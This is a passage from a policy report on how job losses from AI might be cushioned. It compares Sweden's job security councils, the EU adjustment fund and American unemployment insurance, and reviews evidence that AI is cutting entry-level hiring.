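If the remaining 60 percent went to maximum-size grants, it would run out after five companies. The procedure is also slow for support meant to come before a layoff. A company has 14 weeks to make its request, the government then has 15 working days to apply, and the Commission has 50 working days to assess a complete application. If each took the full time allowed, 27 weeks would pass before the EU's institutions voted. The fund's current rules expire at the end of 2027.

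### Five jobs in each of a thousand firms

If AI took over most translation and 1,000 firms each laid off five translators, 5,000 people would lose their jobs, five times as many as in the Cora case.

In Sweden, each of the translators could go to a council. The firms would cite a shortage of work as the reason for the layoffs, and the levy would already have raised the money. It wouldn't matter that the losses were spread across 1,000 firms. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the same losses could have required 1,000 separate petitions.

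The EU fund would probably not cover displaced translators. No single firm comes near the required 200 redundancies. Governments can also combine job losses at several firms in the same region over six months, as Spain did for workers from 20 companies in Galicia. But the EU has about 240 regions of the relevant size, so 5,000 translators spread evenly would come to about 21 per region, and even 40,000 would come to about 167, which is still below the threshold.

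The translators might qualify if they all lived in one country. Sweden has eight such regions, each of which would have 625 displaced translators if the layoffs came within six months, but only about 62 in any half-year if they were spread over five years. A government could try to reach 200 by adding people from other occupations, but someone would have to notice the pattern and collect records from hundreds of small employers. The new aid for people who are about to lose their jobs would not help them, because it covers only collective redundancies, and five people leaving a firm don't normally count as one.

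The EU fund no longer requires proof of what caused the layoffs, but it still excludes workers who lose their jobs a few at a time, because it requires a minimum number to be laid off together. Removing the kind of investigation that made Trade Adjustment Assistance so slow is therefore not enough to reach them.

Many translators are freelancers, and because nobody pays the levy for them, they can apply for Sweden's study grant but not for the councils' transition support. The EU fund accepts self-employed people whose work has disappeared, provided there are enough of them.

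A council can also see which occupations its clients come from. In *AI:s påverkan på uppsägningar av tjänstemän under 2023–2025* (2026), TRR sorted about 50,000 laid-off office workers into three broad groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect. The most exposed group made up 60 percent of the total in 2023 and 58 percent in 2025, and its members found work about as quickly as the others. But TRR's counsellors had met medical secretaries whose employers had cut staff after introducing AI record systems, and had seen something similar in customer service. Groups this broad could easily hide such cuts, since another 200 medical secretaries would have changed the 2025 shares by less than one percentage point.

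### Could it work without collective agreements?

About one in 10 American employees belongs to a union, so an American copy of TRR would cover very few people. Sweden has already had to solve a smaller version of this problem. Since 2022, a public body has used private contractors to offer up to 12 months of advice to workers whose employers have no collective agreement. The state also reimburses employers who pay a registered council for an equivalent service, up to 0.15 percent of their payroll.

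A similar levy in the United States would raise about $20 billion a year, which is 0.15 percent of the roughly $13 trillion paid in wages and salaries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.4 million displaced workers over three years, or about 2.5 million a year, so the levy would provide around $8,000 for each of them. Nobody would need to prove that AI or imports had caused the layoff.

Early notice would be harder to copy. American federal law generally requires 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff at a larger employer, but a firm can usually lay off five translators without notice. Swedes on fixed-term contracts show what might happen without early notice. Their support typically starts the day after the job ends, and about 40 percent of them avoid unemployment, compared with 50 percent of people dismissed for shortage of work. They also make up about 14 percent of employees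 but only 3 to 7 percent of the people who get transition support, possibly because many have never heard of it, and a workplace with no union may have nobody to tell them.

The politics would be even harder. Swedish employers accepted the 2022 reform partly because it made dismissals easier, but most American employers can already dismiss people almost at will and would get little in return for paying a new levy. Congress could impose the levy anyway, but it would have to overcome employers' opposition.

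The funding rule could work in a country with weak unions, and so could helping workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. A country that copied only the counsellors, without the notice periods or income support, would be adopting the part with the weakest evidence.

### The response on the five yardsticks

| Yardstick | Swedish job security councils | EU fund |
|---|---|---|
| Aid per displaced worker | Very roughly 75,000 kronor ($7,500) of levy money per laid-off office worker, on top of unemployment benefits | About €3,800 in the Cora case and €6,800 in the Spanish one, mostly for services |
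| Share reached | Nearly all employees with enough recent work are eligible; about 37,000 people start each year, but few on fixed-term contracts | Enough money for about 7,600 people a year across the EU |
| Speed | Typically starts two to two and a half months before the last day of work | About ten months from closure to Parliament's approval in the Cora case, though services can start earlier |
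| Duration | Up to 12 months of basic support, sometimes longer, and up to 44 weeks of study grants | Up to 24 months of services after the EU's decision |
| Compensation or restriction | Compensation, with looser dismissal rules in return since 2022 | Compensation |

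## Which workers AI exposes, and how visible their losses are

A Swedish job security council can help a translator without knowing why the job disappeared. In the United States, extra help usually requires a new political decision, so somebody must first notice that a group of workers is in trouble. By December 2026, there was fairly good evidence that young people were having more trouble entering the occupations most exposed to AI. Very little of this showed up as layoffs, and economists still disagreed about how much of it AI had caused.

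### A weak job market with few layoffs

The unemployment rate was only 4.0 percent in November 2026, but Rainey reports that the labour force had shrunk by 1 million people in a year and that wages had risen 3 percent while prices rose 3.7 percent. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) adds that revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the two previous months. The economist Heather Long called this a "low hire, low fire" market, in which people with jobs mostly keep them but people without jobs struggle to find one.

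The most direct count of layoffs blamed on AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tallies the cuts employers announce. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 692,510 announced cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report on the same release. That was 21 percent of the total and 160 percent more than a year earlier.

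The AI cuts average about 13,000 a month, less than 1 percent of the 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month. Displacing Klein's 8 million people over five years would take 133,000 cuts a month, about ten times as many.

The monthly figures are erratic. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, and the technology can't have improved that much in a month. A few large announcements probably explain the jump. Consumer goods companies announced more cuts than in any month since at least 2012, and Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm notes in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were now citing AI.

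Employers' explanations for layoffs aren't very reliable either. Brookings notes in a research review that a chief executive can more proudly blame AI than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. The management scholar Peter Cappelli said in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* that some announcements are spin for investors. Companies also cut staff in one area to pay for AI in another, in which case AI is a real reason for the layoffs even though it isn't doing the work of the people laid off.

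A company that fears angry customers or a fight with a union has the opposite incentive, and may describe an AI layoff as ordinary restructuring. So the true number of AI layoffs could be higher or lower than Challenger's count.

### What it means to be exposed

Most studies don't observe AI replacing anyone. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do and then check whether employment has changed more in the exposed ones. A common measure comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who asked human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4 whether AI, sometimes with extra software, could at least halve the time needed for each task. An occupation's exposure is then roughly:

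exposure = tasks AI could speed up that much ÷ all tasks in the occupation

If a translator's job has 20 tasks and 15 of them pass the test, its exposure is 75 percent. The number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the cut-off. *AI versus the China Shock*, published in June 2026 by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, uses this measure and puts 27 percent of American workers in occupations where at least half of the tasks are exposed, but less than 1 percent in occupations where at least 90 percent are.

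High exposure doesn't mean a job will disappear. Cheaper work can attract more customers, as it did for accountants after spreadsheets were introduced, and a job can survive with a different mix of tasks.

Other studies measure how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, counts how often people ask the company's Claude models for help with each kind of task. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on use, so the same office clerk can rank high in one study and low in another.

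### Missing young workers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from data from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compared people of the same age.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Relative to their less exposed peers, employment of young people in exposed occupations was therefore:

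(1 − 0.11) ÷ (1 + 0.10) ≈ 0.81

It was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The falls were largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

For young people, the difference between exposed occupations and others was in hiring. Firms weren't pushing them out; the rate at which they left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere.

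A gap of this size can be almost invisible in the totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10 percent of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. The difference between an 11 percent fall and a 10 percent rise is 21 points, so the missing jobs come to at most:

10% × 57% × 21% ≈ 1.2% of all jobs in the sample

Total employment at these firms still rose by about 6 percent.

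Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and some of their later decline only reversed that boom. For the youngest workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The pandemic can't easily explain the remaining 17 points. But when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the fall since 2022 was 9 points rather than 18. Perhaps something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling, hurt educated young workers. Or AI might be best at the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of its effect.

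The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's large household survey, small enough to be chance, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration. Applying the 19 percent figure to the whole country would be a mistake.

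Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) reached a similar result with different data, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*. They used the résumés of 62 million workers at about 285,000 firms and identified companies that had begun recruiting specialists to introduce AI. Junior employment then fell at those companies, again because they hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept growing.

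### Why other studies find little effect

Several studies have found no harm, or even gains. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found that unemployment had risen less among workers in exposed occupations than among others. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) matched a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to government records and found that using AI had no effect on their earnings or hours. Johnston and Makridis (2026) compared the same industry in different American states. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7 percent higher and employment about 4 percent.

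Most of these results are compatible with the payroll study, which also found no widespread displacement. The outcomes they measure could easily miss young people who were never hired. The American household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Data on the earnings and hours of people who already have jobs leave out anyone a firm decided not to hire. Total employment in an industry can also hide a fall in junior jobs, since it still rises if firms add ten experienced workers and employ five fewer juniors.

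Researchers disagree more sharply about what happened to young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found that job postings in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT, and they think rising interest rates fit the timing better. But the payroll gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it barely changes when adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to them.

Remote work is a stronger rival explanation, since junior employees are harder to train remotely. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and early-career hiring largely disappears after accounting for remote work. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that the study measured remote work precisely, firm by firm, but used only a rough rating of each occupation's exposure to AI. The same desk jobs score high on both, and when two causes overlap this way, a regression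 tends to assign more of the effect to the one measured better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

AI has probably contributed to the decline in entry-level hiring, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Brookings warns that even a solid finding about today's models could soon be out of date.

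### Exposed workers compared with those hurt by Chinese imports

EIG thinks comparisons with the China shock are too gloomy. It compared workers exposed to AI with the 5 percent of workers, about 6 million people, whose industries faced the largest growth in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. The table uses EIG's broadest group of AI-exposed workers, those in jobs where at least half of the tasks are exposed.

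| | Exposed to Chinese imports | Exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% |
| Typical education | High school or less | Bachelor's degree or higher |
| Share with an advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Share in the top third of earners | About 33% | 43% |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed local labour markets, relative to the average | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

These differences matter because low-paid workers in the industries most exposed to Chinese competition lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' pay over 16 years, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing. Scattered job losses are also easier to absorb, because a clerk laid off in a city with thousands of other employers has better prospects than a furniture worker in a town whose factories are all closing.

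But well-paid factory workers did well partly because they could move to industries that didn't face Chinese competition. An accountant who loses a job to AI may find that it has also reduced hiring in finance and consulting. The general evidence on whether education protects displaced workers is also mixed. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites one study in which displaced graduates took a 20 percent pay cut and high-school dropouts took a 3 percent cut, and another in which more educated workers lost less.

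EIG concedes that the AI shock could be much worse if it came quickly and displaced most of the exposed workers, but thinks this is unlikely because data centres take time to build. It also argues that interest rate cuts would help more with a broad national loss than they did with losses in a few manufacturing towns. Klein makes a similar point about large shocks.

### Six million people with less to fall back on

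Averages for exposed workers combine lawyers with receptionists. Manning and Aguirre tried to separate them by rating 356 occupations, covering 96 percent of the workforce, on how well people in them could cope with losing a job. Their index has four parts:

- savings that people can quickly turn into cash, after subtracting debts
- how well their skills transfer to other occupations, especially growing ones
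- how many jobs there are where they live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, who find it harder to get rehired

Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median for capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt, and most of them do clerical and administrative work. Their share of the local workforce is highest in college towns and state capitals in the Midwest and Mountain West, though the largest numbers live in big cities.

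This group is about as large as the one EIG counted as highly exposed to Chinese imports. Millions of people could therefore face serious hardship even though EIG's averages are reassuring, especially if AI becomes as common in clerical work as the exposure ratings suggest it could.

An important weakness of the index is that its main version treats a large share of workers over 55 as a disadvantage but not a large share of very young workers, although there is more evidence of harm to the young than to any other group. The index also rates whole occupations, so a junior analyst with student debt gets the same score as a colleague with a paid-off house.

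### Who is likely to be heard

Educated, well-paid people vote more and know more people with influence, so politicians would find them harder to ignore than most workers who fear for their jobs. They also live in every congressional district, and a quarter of the workforce is enough people to make insurance attractive to many voters.

But losses spread across the country are less visible in any one place. Suppose a shock eliminates 1 percent of jobs in the average local labour market, and each area's losses are proportional to its exposure. The ten worst-hit areas would lose 5.8 percent of their jobs if the shock followed the geography of Chinese imports, but 1.2 percent if it followed the geography of AI. In an area with 100,000 jobs, losing 5,800 could close shops and dominate a local election, while losing 1,200 would give no member of Congress a special reason to speak for displaced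 marketers.

Workers within an exposed occupation may also have different interests. If firms keep their senior staff but stop hiring juniors, the people who run the professional associations do not lose out, and some earn more because of AI. They have little reason to campaign for people who were never hired and so never became members.

Clerical workers need the most help and probably have the least influence. Lobbying by professionals would help them if it led to better benefits for everyone, but not if each profession sought protection for itself.

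### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

A layoff leaves much more evidence than other ways of losing work. The employer has a record of who was laid off and when, and the worker can usually claim benefits.

| What happens | Is there a layoff to count? | Can the person usually claim unemployment benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| An employer lays someone off | Yes | Yes, with enough recent work |
| Someone quits and the employer doesn't fill the post | No | No |
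| A graduate applies for a job that no longer exists | No | No |
| A freelancer loses clients | No | No |
| A worker keeps the job for lower pay | No | No |

Unfilled vacancies can shrink an occupation surprisingly fast. Americans quit 3.4 million jobs in September 2026, about 2 percent of all jobs. If a fraction q of an employer's staff quits each month and it replaces none of them, the share of posts still filled after n months is:

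(1 − q)ⁿ

If 2 percent of workers quit each month and aren't replaced, 22 percent of the posts are gone within a year. Office workers may quit less often, particularly when other firms aren't hiring, but even if only 1 percent leave each month, the staff shrinks by 11 percent in a year and 30 percent in three. A company could cut as deeply as Procter & Gamble without dismissing anyone. It wouldn't have to announce the cut or say whether AI was the reason unless a disclosure law required it.

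Freelancers have probably felt the effects of AI earlier than employees. A study of a large freelancing platform, described by the Foundation for American Innovation, found that postings for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to postings for manual work within months of ChatGPT's release. Postings for image work fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived. Separate company spending data show that more than half of the firms that hired freelancers in 2022 had stopped by 2025. Some of those firms might have stopped anyway, but freelancers' share of budgets fell as spending on AI grew.

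These losses barely affect official figures. A freelance translator who goes from five regular clients to two still counts as employed in the household survey and was never in the payroll data.

Lower pay is equally hard to see. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed workers, but their data exclude bonuses, commissions and overtime. A translator whose clients now pay a lower rate for correcting machine translations earns less while still having work. Someone who fails to get into a profession and takes a worse job also earns less than they would have, though no employer has cut their pay.

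The most common loss so far may be jobs that employers stop offering. Suppose a publisher used to hire ten graduates a year and now hires two. Nobody can say which eight people would have got the other jobs, and those people may also have applied to dozens of other employers. If they are still looking for work, they count as unemployed, but without a previous occupation. If they work in a café, they count as employed, and if they return to college and stop looking, they aren't in the labour force. Because they never had the job, the government's survey of displaced workers leaves them out, and they usually haven't earned enough to qualify for unemployment benefits.

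Figures for recent graduates as a group suggest that their job prospects have worsened relative to those of other workers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, American workers as a whole used to be about 30 percent more likely to be unemployed than recent graduates. Recent graduates are now about a third more likely to be unemployed than the workforce as a whole, and computer science graduates have one of the highest unemployment rates of any major.

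Any one person's trouble finding work, though, always has another possible explanation. A graduate with 50 rejections may have chosen the wrong degree, interviewed badly or applied in a bad year, and even the graduate can't tell whether AI made the difference. A laid-off factory worker could at least point to a closed factory. If Klein is right that people blame the unemployed when most others still have work, young people who never got hired are especially easy to blame.

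## Unemployment insurance and its national triggers

Workers laid off because of AI can usually claim unemployment insurance. The regular weekly payment doesn't depend on how many other people are out of work, but it usually stops after 26 weeks. Longer support depends on high unemployment across a whole state or a vote in Congress, and neither is likely when one occupation collapses in an otherwise healthy economy.

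### Who can claim

States write their own unemployment insurance rules within broad federal limits. The Congressional Research Service explains that claimants generally need enough earnings over a 12-month period, must have lost their job through no fault of their own, and must be looking for work. The earnings must come from jobs on which an employer paid unemployment tax, so the self-employed are the largest group left out.

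An average of 1.9 million people claimed benefits each week in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). That is about 27 percent of the 7.1 million people unemployed in October 2026, almost the same share as in 2019. Many of the others had quit, had never held a job or had used up their benefits, but some could have claimed and didn't. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 government finding that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people hadn't applied. Confusing rules and a complicated application put some of them off.

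Employers also have a reason to dispute claims, because states charge a higher tax rate to firms whose former staff collect more benefits. In principle, this makes a company pay for some of the unemployment it causes. But federal law only requires states to tax the first $7,000 of each employee's annual pay, with a top rate of at least 5.4 percent. A state that set only these minimums would charge employers at the top rate $378 per employee a year, and a firm that had replaced most of its staff with AI would owe this for only the few employees it had left.

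### Half of wages, up to a cap

Most states replace half of a worker's wages, up to a maximum:

weekly benefit = the smaller of (50% × old weekly wage) and (the state's cap)

In July 2025, the cap on weekly benefits ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $1,051 in Massachusetts. The cap limits benefits once half the old wage exceeds it, which happens at about $24,000 a year in Mississippi and $109,000 in Massachusetts. An accountant who had earned $100,000 would get 50 percent of that wage in Massachusetts but 12 percent in Mississippi. A clerk who had earned $40,000 would get 31 percent in Mississippi.

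Low caps on unemployment benefits are a particular problem for AI displacement because many exposed workers are well paid. They may have savings, but they also tend to have mortgages based on their old salaries.

Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina can cut this to 12 weeks, depending on economic conditions, while Massachusetts can pay for up to 30. The average claim in the 2025 fiscal year lasted 15.4 weeks and paid $464 a week, or about $7,100 in total.

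### When states add more weeks

Congress created Extended Benefits in 1970 to automatically add weeks of unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. The state and the federal government each pay half the cost. The programme uses two measures, the familiar total unemployment rate and the insured unemployment rate, which counts only people claiming regular benefits as a share of the workers the system covers.

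| Trigger | Condition | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Required in every state | Insured rate over 13 weeks ≥ 5%, and ≥ 1.2 × the average for the same weeks in the previous two years | Up to 13 |
| Optional | Insured rate ≥ 6% | Up to 13 |
| Optional | Total rate ≥ 6.5%, and ≥ 1.1 × the rate for the same weeks in either of the previous two years | Up to 13 |
| Optional, at a higher rate | Total rate ≥ 8%, with the same comparison | Up to 20 |

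No state has paid Extended Benefits for a period of unemployment since April 9, 2022. Yet about 2 million Americans were long-term unemployed in September 2026 (Brown 2026, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). The number of claimants nationwide would have to roughly quadruple for the insured unemployment rate to reach 5 percent.

The comparison with previous years makes the programme a poor fit for lasting job losses. Suppose a state's total unemployment rate rises from 4 to 7 percent and stays there. In the first two years, 7 percent is well over 1.1 times the earlier rate of 4 percent, so a state with the optional trigger pays the extra weeks. By the third year, the rate has been 7 percent for both previous years, so the trigger turns off even though job prospects haven't improved. Payments then stop at once, even for people who haven't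 used all their extra weeks.

Another flaw in the insured rate is that it leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits, so it can fall when people run out of benefits without finding work.

States could adopt the more responsive optional triggers, but they would have to pay half the cost. When the federal government temporarily paid the full cost during the pandemic, 13 states adopted triggers based on the total unemployment rate, but set them to expire when the full federal funding ended.

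### Nine votes in Congress since 1958

Congress has created temporary extra benefits nine times. This table shows the unemployment rate in the month each law passed, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' historical series.

| Year | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| 1958 | 7.3% |
| 1961 | 6.9% |
| 1971 | 6.0% |
| 1974 | 7.2% |
| 1982 | 10.1% |
| 1991 | 7.0% |
| 2002 | 5.7% |
| 2008 | 5.6% |
| 2020 | 4.4% |

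All nine were responses to recessions, although some passed after the economy had begun growing again. The first followed a rise in unemployment to 5.1 million people in April 1958. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Temporary Unemployment Compensation Act of 1958* (1958), the House passed it by an overwhelming majority and the administration fully approved of it. Congress passed seven of the nine after it had created Extended Benefits, which suggests that the automatic programme hasn't been enough on its own.

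There was no fixed level of unemployment at which Congress acted. In 2008, it voted for extra weeks at 5.6 percent, when the rate was rising quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014) lists 11 later laws that amended that programme. At its most generous, a worker in one of the hardest-hit states could collect:

26 regular weeks + 53 temporary weeks + 20 weeks of Extended Benefits = 99 weeks

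The temporary programme ended in December 2013, when unemployment was 6.7 percent. The rate was higher than when the programme began, but it was falling. Lawmakers seem to have responded more to whether the economy was getting worse than to how many people were out of work, both then and when they let pandemic relief expire.

None of the nine programmes was for a single occupation. The closest was in April 2003, when Congress gave longer benefits to workers laid off by airlines, airports and related firms because of the September 11 attacks or the war in Iraq. These workers shared an industry but had many different occupations. Congress was also adding to an existing recession programme, and the cause of the layoffs was widely known. Translators who lose work to AI during an economic boom would have neither advantage.

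### Wyden's bill

In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, who had negotiated the pandemic benefits for the Democrats, published a draft bill to reform unemployment insurance. He calls existing support "brittle and out of date" in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). A separate proposal would tax data centres to help fund aid for workers.

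Much of the bill would improve benefits regardless of the unemployment rate. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and replace 75 percent of wages, up to a cap of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. States would have until January 2028 to comply. If a state's average wage were $1,200 a week, its cap would be at least $800. The accountant who had earned $100,000 would then get at least 42 percent of that wage, much more than 12 percent but still far below 75.

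The bill would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the regular system, including gig workers. Wyden's 2025 version set the allowance at $250 a week and included people entering the labour force for the first time, according to the Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025). Such an allowance could help graduates who can't find a first job because employers are using AI instead, even though nobody could prove which of them AI had kept out of work.

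*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the bill's longest benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. The 2025 version was more generous, adding 52 weeks to the regular 26 at that rate and offering smaller extensions starting at 5.5 percent.

### Why 8 million lost jobs might not trigger extra weeks

The national unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and the labour force was about 170.7 million. The table below assumes that job losses happen at a steady pace, each displaced worker searches for six months before finding a job, and nobody else's employment changes.

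| Job losses | Extra people unemployed at any one time | National unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million over five years | 0.8 million | 4.5% |
| 8 million over one year | 4 million | 6.3% |
| 80 million over five years | 8 million | 8.7% |

Only the loss of 80 million jobs would trigger the 52 weeks of benefits in Wyden's bill. Starting from the 4.3 percent unemployment rate Klein cites would raise the two five-year results to 4.8 and 9.0 percent, but the outcome would be the same.

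The threshold for gradual losses is remarkably high. Raising unemployment from 4.0 to 8.5 percent takes another 7.7 million unemployed people at the same time. If each of them is out of work for six months and the losses continue for five years, employers have to displace:

7.7 million × (60 months ÷ 6 months) = 77 million people

Reaching even the 5.5 percent threshold in the 2025 version would require about 26 million people to lose their jobs over five years. Klein's 8 million job losses could reach that threshold in the same period only if each person took about 19 months to find work.

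These results depend heavily on how long people are unemployed. If the 80 million found work after five months instead of six, unemployment would be 7.9 percent, too low for the 52 weeks. But with so many people competing for jobs, the average search would probably take much longer than six months. Displaced workers who gave up looking, as many did in areas exposed to Chinese imports, would lower the unemployment rate because they would no longer be counted as unemployed.

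The 2025 version also had a trigger that is better at detecting small shocks. It would add 13 weeks of benefits in every state when the national unemployment rate, averaged over three months, was at least 0.5 points above its lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months. If employers suddenly began displacing 133,000 people a month, the pace of Klein's 8 million over five years, unemployment would rise by 0.47 points within six months and then level off, just short of the threshold. If each job search took seven months, the increase would be 0.55 points, enough to turn the trigger on. But it would turn off after a few months because the higher rate would have become part of the comparison, even though the layoffs would continue for another four years.

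A worker doesn't need the extra weeks any less because the national rate is low. Suppose each of the 8 million has a one-in-six chance of finding a job every month, so that the average search lasts six months. The share still looking after half a year is:

(1 − 1/6)⁶ ≈ 33%

About 2.7 million people would use up 26 weeks of benefits without finding work. In the mass scenario, someone with the same skills who also failed to find work could get another 26 weeks.

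Job losses in a single occupation would fall even further short of the threshold. If unemployment triples from 3 to 9 percent in an occupation of 3 million people, another 180,000 people are out of work and the national rate rises by only 0.1 points. State triggers wouldn't help much either. A state with 2 percent of the country's labour force might have 3,600 of the newly unemployed, but raising its rate from 4.0 to 6.5 percent would take about 85,000.

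Wyden's bill also addresses smaller losses through its Transition Wages programme, which would support people displaced by AI while they retrain, whatever the national unemployment rate. Blake reports that they could receive up to 26 additional weeks of support, and also cites a Roll Call article that describes income support lasting up to two years. The programme would need a way to decide whose job loss counts as AI displacement. A similar question caused much trouble for Trade Adjustment Assistance.

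Blake thought the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled committee. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump could veto the bill. By July 2026, the current Congress had enacted only one change to unemployment insurance, which stops people who had earned at least $1 million from receiving certain federal benefits. The Congressional Budget Office expected this to cut spending by less than $500,000 over a decade.

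### Aid for any job loss, or only for AI

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* calls for improving benefits for everyone instead of creating "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders". Unemployment insurance already exists in every state, and nobody knows which occupations will need help. A decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists. Demand for radiologists has since grown, so a special programme for them would have helped the wrong people.

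The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also recommends higher, longer-lasting and more widely available benefits for all workers. It warns that eligibility for a separate AI programme would be hard to define and that the programme would depend on Congress to renew it. Trade Adjustment Assistance had both problems.

AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* disagrees, arguing that the American system dates from a very different economy and that AI could leave people unemployed for a long time before new jobs appear, if any do. A special programme could offer these workers more than voters would give everyone, and a tax on AI companies could pay for it. But long unemployment is just as damaging when it has another cause, so this argument supports longer benefits more than it supports checking whether AI caused the job loss.

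The Argument's own historical evidence, research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on the automation of telephone exchanges, shows why the current universal system isn't enough. Young people found other careers, but the operators who lost their jobs suffered. If AI has the same effect, the economy as a whole could adapt well while experienced workers need far more than 26 weeks of help.

Some doubt that AI requires any special preparation. The American Action Forum points out that the unemployment insurance system survived April 2020, when 20 million people lost their jobs, and expects it to survive AI too. It accepts that there may be good reasons to reform the system but thinks they are unrelated to why people are out of work.

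This is a good reply to predictions that AI layoffs will overwhelm the system. A loss of 133,000 jobs a month is tiny by comparison. But the system coped in 2020 partly because Congress quickly expanded it. Even then, 19 states and territories had to borrow $34.1 billion from the federal government by the end of that September, and California still owed $18.7 billion in June 2026. Gradual displacement by AI would strain the system much less, but workers would have to rely on its ordinary rules, which is why Klein's smaller shock is worrying.

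### Too short for a new career

Unemployment insurance supports people while they look for another job, and a job search usually takes less time than learning a new occupation. Participants in Trade Adjustment Assistance spent an average of 80 weeks in the programme. Most states' unemployment benefits last about a third as long, and even 52 weeks of benefits wouldn't cover a two-year course.

The extra time can still be useful. Brollo (2024), in *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation*, found evidence that unemployment insurance helped American workers displaced by automation find jobs that suited them better. Someone who already has transferable skills may need a few more months to search rather than a new qualification.

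Work-search requirements can also interfere with full-time study. States must exempt workers in training they have approved, but a worker who chooses another course may lose benefits. In November 2026, the Trump administration proposed requiring at least five job-search activities a week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026). Many states currently require two or three. The Labor Department says a national minimum would keep claimants more closely attached to the labour market. The minimum makes sense for someone whose occupation is hiring, but a translator might spend hours applying for jobs that hardly exist any more.

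Health insurance may be an even bigger obstacle. Edwards (2026), an economist, calls it the main barrier to a long-term unemployment programme. Most Americans who lose a job with health cover can keep the same plan only if they also pay their former employer's share of the cost. Medicaid requires a low income and now has a work requirement. A family could easily spend most of a $475 weekly benefit on insurance, leaving little to live on during a long course.

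### A trigger for a single occupation

Congress could make benefits last longer when unemployment rises sharply in one occupation, even if the national rate is low. It wouldn't need to vote each time or ask anyone to prove that AI was the cause. The trigger could use a claims rate for each occupation:

claims rate = current claimants who last worked in the occupation ÷ (people employed in it + these claimants)

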